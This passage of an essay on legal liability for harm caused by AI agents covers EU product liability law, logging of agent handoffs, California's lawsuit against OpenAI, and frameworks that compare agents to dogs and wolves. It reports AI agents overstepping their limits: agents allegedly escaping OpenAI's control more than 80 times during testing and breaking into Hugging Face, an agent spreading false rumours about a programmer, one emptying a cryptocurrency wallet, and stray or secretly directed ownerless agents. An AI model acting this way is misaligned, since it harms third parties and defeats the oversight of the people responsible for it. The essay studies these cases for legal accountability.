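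Product liability is changing much sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons from products that reach the market or enter service after that date. As of June, only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation. On 4 December, the law firm Matheson reported in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Ireland had not published a draft.

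The directive would help Fay if she lived in the EU and Ben had released the agent after the deadline. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product even when customers use it over the Internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. If Fay presented a plausible claim, a court could order Ben's company to disclose its test records. If the company refused, the court could presume the agent was defective, and the company would have to prove otherwise.

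Under another change, described in Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the factors courts consider when judging whether a product is defective will include the risks of connecting it to other products. So Ben could no longer rely entirely on showing that each agent worked well alone.

Under the directive, Ana would not be liable if she gave her software away outside any business, but Ben's company could be liable for a defect in her tool after building it into a commercial product. This protects a volunteer while leaving the victim someone to sue. The hospitals could not use the directive to recover the cost of replacement gloves, because only natural persons can claim.

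### When agents choose other firms' agents

These rules work best when investigators can say in advance who supplied what. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that the rules fail when an agent chooses other companies' agents while running. Suppose Ben's agent asks another firm's agent for a forecast, and that agent has a third firm's agent check prices. Dana approved an order, but nobody chose this combination of agents or knew it would exist.

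Srinivasan identifies a problem for each of three doctrines:

- Product liability has rules for manufacturers who assemble a product from other companies' components. They assume that someone selected those components beforehand, so it is unclear whether Ben's company counts as the assembler when its agent made the selection.
- Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work. That authorisation becomes hard to trace once it passes through several companies' agents.
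- Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need evidence of what each contributed. Agents often keep no record of what they passed to one another.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. The text suggests that every company that developed, modified or used the harmful system loses it. This is harder to apply when a company's agent hires another agent on its own. If the forecast was at fault, Ben's company may argue that it never "used" the forecasting agent, because no one there had heard of it. If a court accepted this argument, companies could regain the defence by adding another layer of agents.

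Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. The log would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Every agent would also carry a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Some of the technical standards already exist, but no law requires companies to use them together in this way.

Such records would settle many factual disputes. In the clinic case, a log could show whether the distributor's warning reached Dana's screen and how long she had to read it. It could also prevent a company from denying that its agent took part. But a log of handoffs would not have shown the cause of the original glove shortage, because the ten purchasing agents never handed work to one another. To show it, the log would have to include every use of Ana's tool, and someone would have to combine the records of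 all ten hospitals.

Even that complete record would not show whether Ben should have tested the agents together, because that depends on what a careful builder would have done. It also would not show how much, if anything, Ben's company should pay Fay. Similarly, the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack helped METR investigate but did not settle who was legally liable.

Srinivasan recognises this and also asks legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. People harmed by a chain of agents would then have a clear first defendant, and that developer could limit which other agents its coordinating agent may use. This rule would not help Fay, because the hospitals' agents had no coordinator.

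### California against OpenAI

A lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face may show how far a court will extend liability without a new rule. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

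IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state also alleges that agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times during testing, a figure it attributes to OpenAI itself.

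OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That reply could also hurt OpenAI's case, because if the labs had identified the danger before July, it is easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

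The state's approach focuses on how the company tested its models and what it told the public, which avoids much of the difficulty of tracing harm through a network. The state does not have to show which of about 700 agents did what, or prove that any employee wanted the attack. Florida took a more conventional approach in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users and included claims of product liability and negligence.

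California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state could count violations differently, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably still matter more than the penalties.

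Little of this would compensate Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said the company has no plans to sue. Unauthorised access can violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a private lawsuit under that law would have to prove intent, a problem the state avoids. Lawyers say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human directing it, according to the Cyprus Mail.

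### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*PNAS*, 2026), Hilbert argues that human intention already shapes every AI system. Machine learning cannot begin until someone chooses what the system should optimise for, and other people then decide how to train, deploy and use it. Hilbert divides these choices into five layers.

| Layer | What people choose | In the hospital example |
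|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise for | The language model's developer and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, design and feedback | The model's developer |
| 2. Deployment | The purpose, instructions, users and safeguards | Ben and Chen |
| 3. Use | The particular request | The ward manager who asks for gloves |
| 4. Continuing care | How to watch for harm and correct it | Dana and others who use or run the agent |

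At each layer, a court would ask whether a harmful choice belonged to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the liability that party should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its maker chooses the sides and their weights, but not which side lands face up. If the maker knows that certain rare results cause damage, it can be liable for failing to redesign the die or warn people who roll it.

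This is a good answer to a developer who says that it never chose the harmful words or actions. It also fits the OpenAI case, where the company set the task, removed safeguards and decided how closely to watch. But Hilbert's claim that the chain of intention never breaks shows only that human choices contributed to every outcome, not that anyone chose badly. Ben intended to keep each hospital supplied, and whether he is liable depends on whether he should have foreseen the shortage. Liability therefore depends mostly on foreseeability, as it already does in negligence.

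The layers also describe one system at a time. They cover most of the people around Dana's agent, including its developer's investors, whom few accounts of responsibility mention. They don't clearly cover Ana, who wrote a tool rather than an AI system, or a worker the agent hires, and they leave out the connection between the ten hospitals, which caused the shortage. Hilbert expects the chain of intention to lengthen as agents direct other agents, but the hospitals' agents did not form a chain.

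Hilbert accepts that liability will often be hard to divide among many companies, and takes the American Superfund law on toxic waste as a model. Under that law, a polluter may have to pay the whole cost of a cleanup unless it proves that its share is separate. A similar rule would make it much easier for Fay to recover her losses. If it also covered Ana, it would be harsh on her, since she might have to pay lawyers and experts to prove that her free tool played only a small part.

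Hilbert also uses the US tax on vaccine doses as a model. The tax pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. A small charge on every purchasing agent could fund payments to patients like Fay in the same way. List considered making owners or operators pay even when they are not at fault, but with a fund, Fay would not even have to identify them.

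### Dogs, wolves and agents without an owner

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard start with the agent's owner rather than the choices behind the agent. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they draw on medieval English law, which treated dogs differently from foxes and wolves. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far they answer to a responsible person or organisation.

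| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The following examples come from an interview with Weinstock in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). If a Pomeranian or a pit bull bites someone, the victim can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a fox or a wolf has nobody to sue. Pit bull owners also have to follow stricter rules before any bite happens.

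The framework's category of domestication combines two different things, having an owner and being under control. For a victim seeking compensation, a known owner matters more than whether the owner could control the animal when it attacked. OpenAI owned and ran the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which is why California knew whom to sue. That makes the agents more like escaped pit bulls than wolves, although Harvard Magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf problem because the agents surprised their makers.

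The framework would class each purchasing agent in the glove shortage as a Pomeranian, and Dana's hospital as the owner of one. It therefore applies easily to Chen's employer. It applies to Ben only if the company behind an agent counts as an owner along with the organisation that uses it, and it does not apply to Ana. Its test for danger also covers one agent at a time, although ten agents that are harmless individually can cause a shortage together.

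Animal law offers a partial remedy because it holds some keepers liable even if they were not careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which a dog's keeper may be strictly liable if they know the dog is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that an AI agent might behave well until it first causes harm, giving its user no warning. Under that approach, the hospitals would probably escape liability for the first shortage but could be liable for a second.

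The framework's main advantage over Hilbert's is that it deals directly with agents that have no traceable owner. Hilbert's layers assume that investigators can identify the person behind each choice. Weinstock expects there may be thousands of layers of agents that report only to other agents, and "stray" agents that keep running after people have forgotten them. People made choices about these agents too, but a victim may be unable to find out who those people were.

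Weinstock would require agents to carry digital collars that identify their owners and permissions. A bank's website could then refuse any agent without one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which an agent could not register without an accountable owner. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and regulated services would stop dealing with it. This would prevent some harm, but an agent could still attack a service that did not check credentials.

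Weinstock also suggests giving ownerless agents a legal status like a corporation's, so that people could sue them. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan objects that legal personhood alone would give a victim a defendant but no assets to collect and no way to make the agent stop. Rajagopalan adds that corporations and other legal persons have always acted through humans whom courts can question, punish and replace. An incorporated agent would therefore need insurance and a human representative, and it would then no longer be truly ownerless.

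A company could also benefit from making its agent appear ownerless. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a firm that appears to cut its ties with an AI system but secretly programs it to keep working for the firm. The paper discusses giving ownership of an untraceable system to whoever owns the server it runs on, much as a landowner may own a wild animal caught on enclosed land. That rule might work for a system on one private machine, but it fits badly when an agent moves between rented computers, whose owners may not know what it is doing.

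If all these measures fail, a victim can recover only from a common fund. Weinstock suggests funding one through industry insurance or the government. Careful owners or taxpayers would then pay for harm done by agents whose owners had stayed hidden, so the fund would need the power to recover its money from any owner found later.
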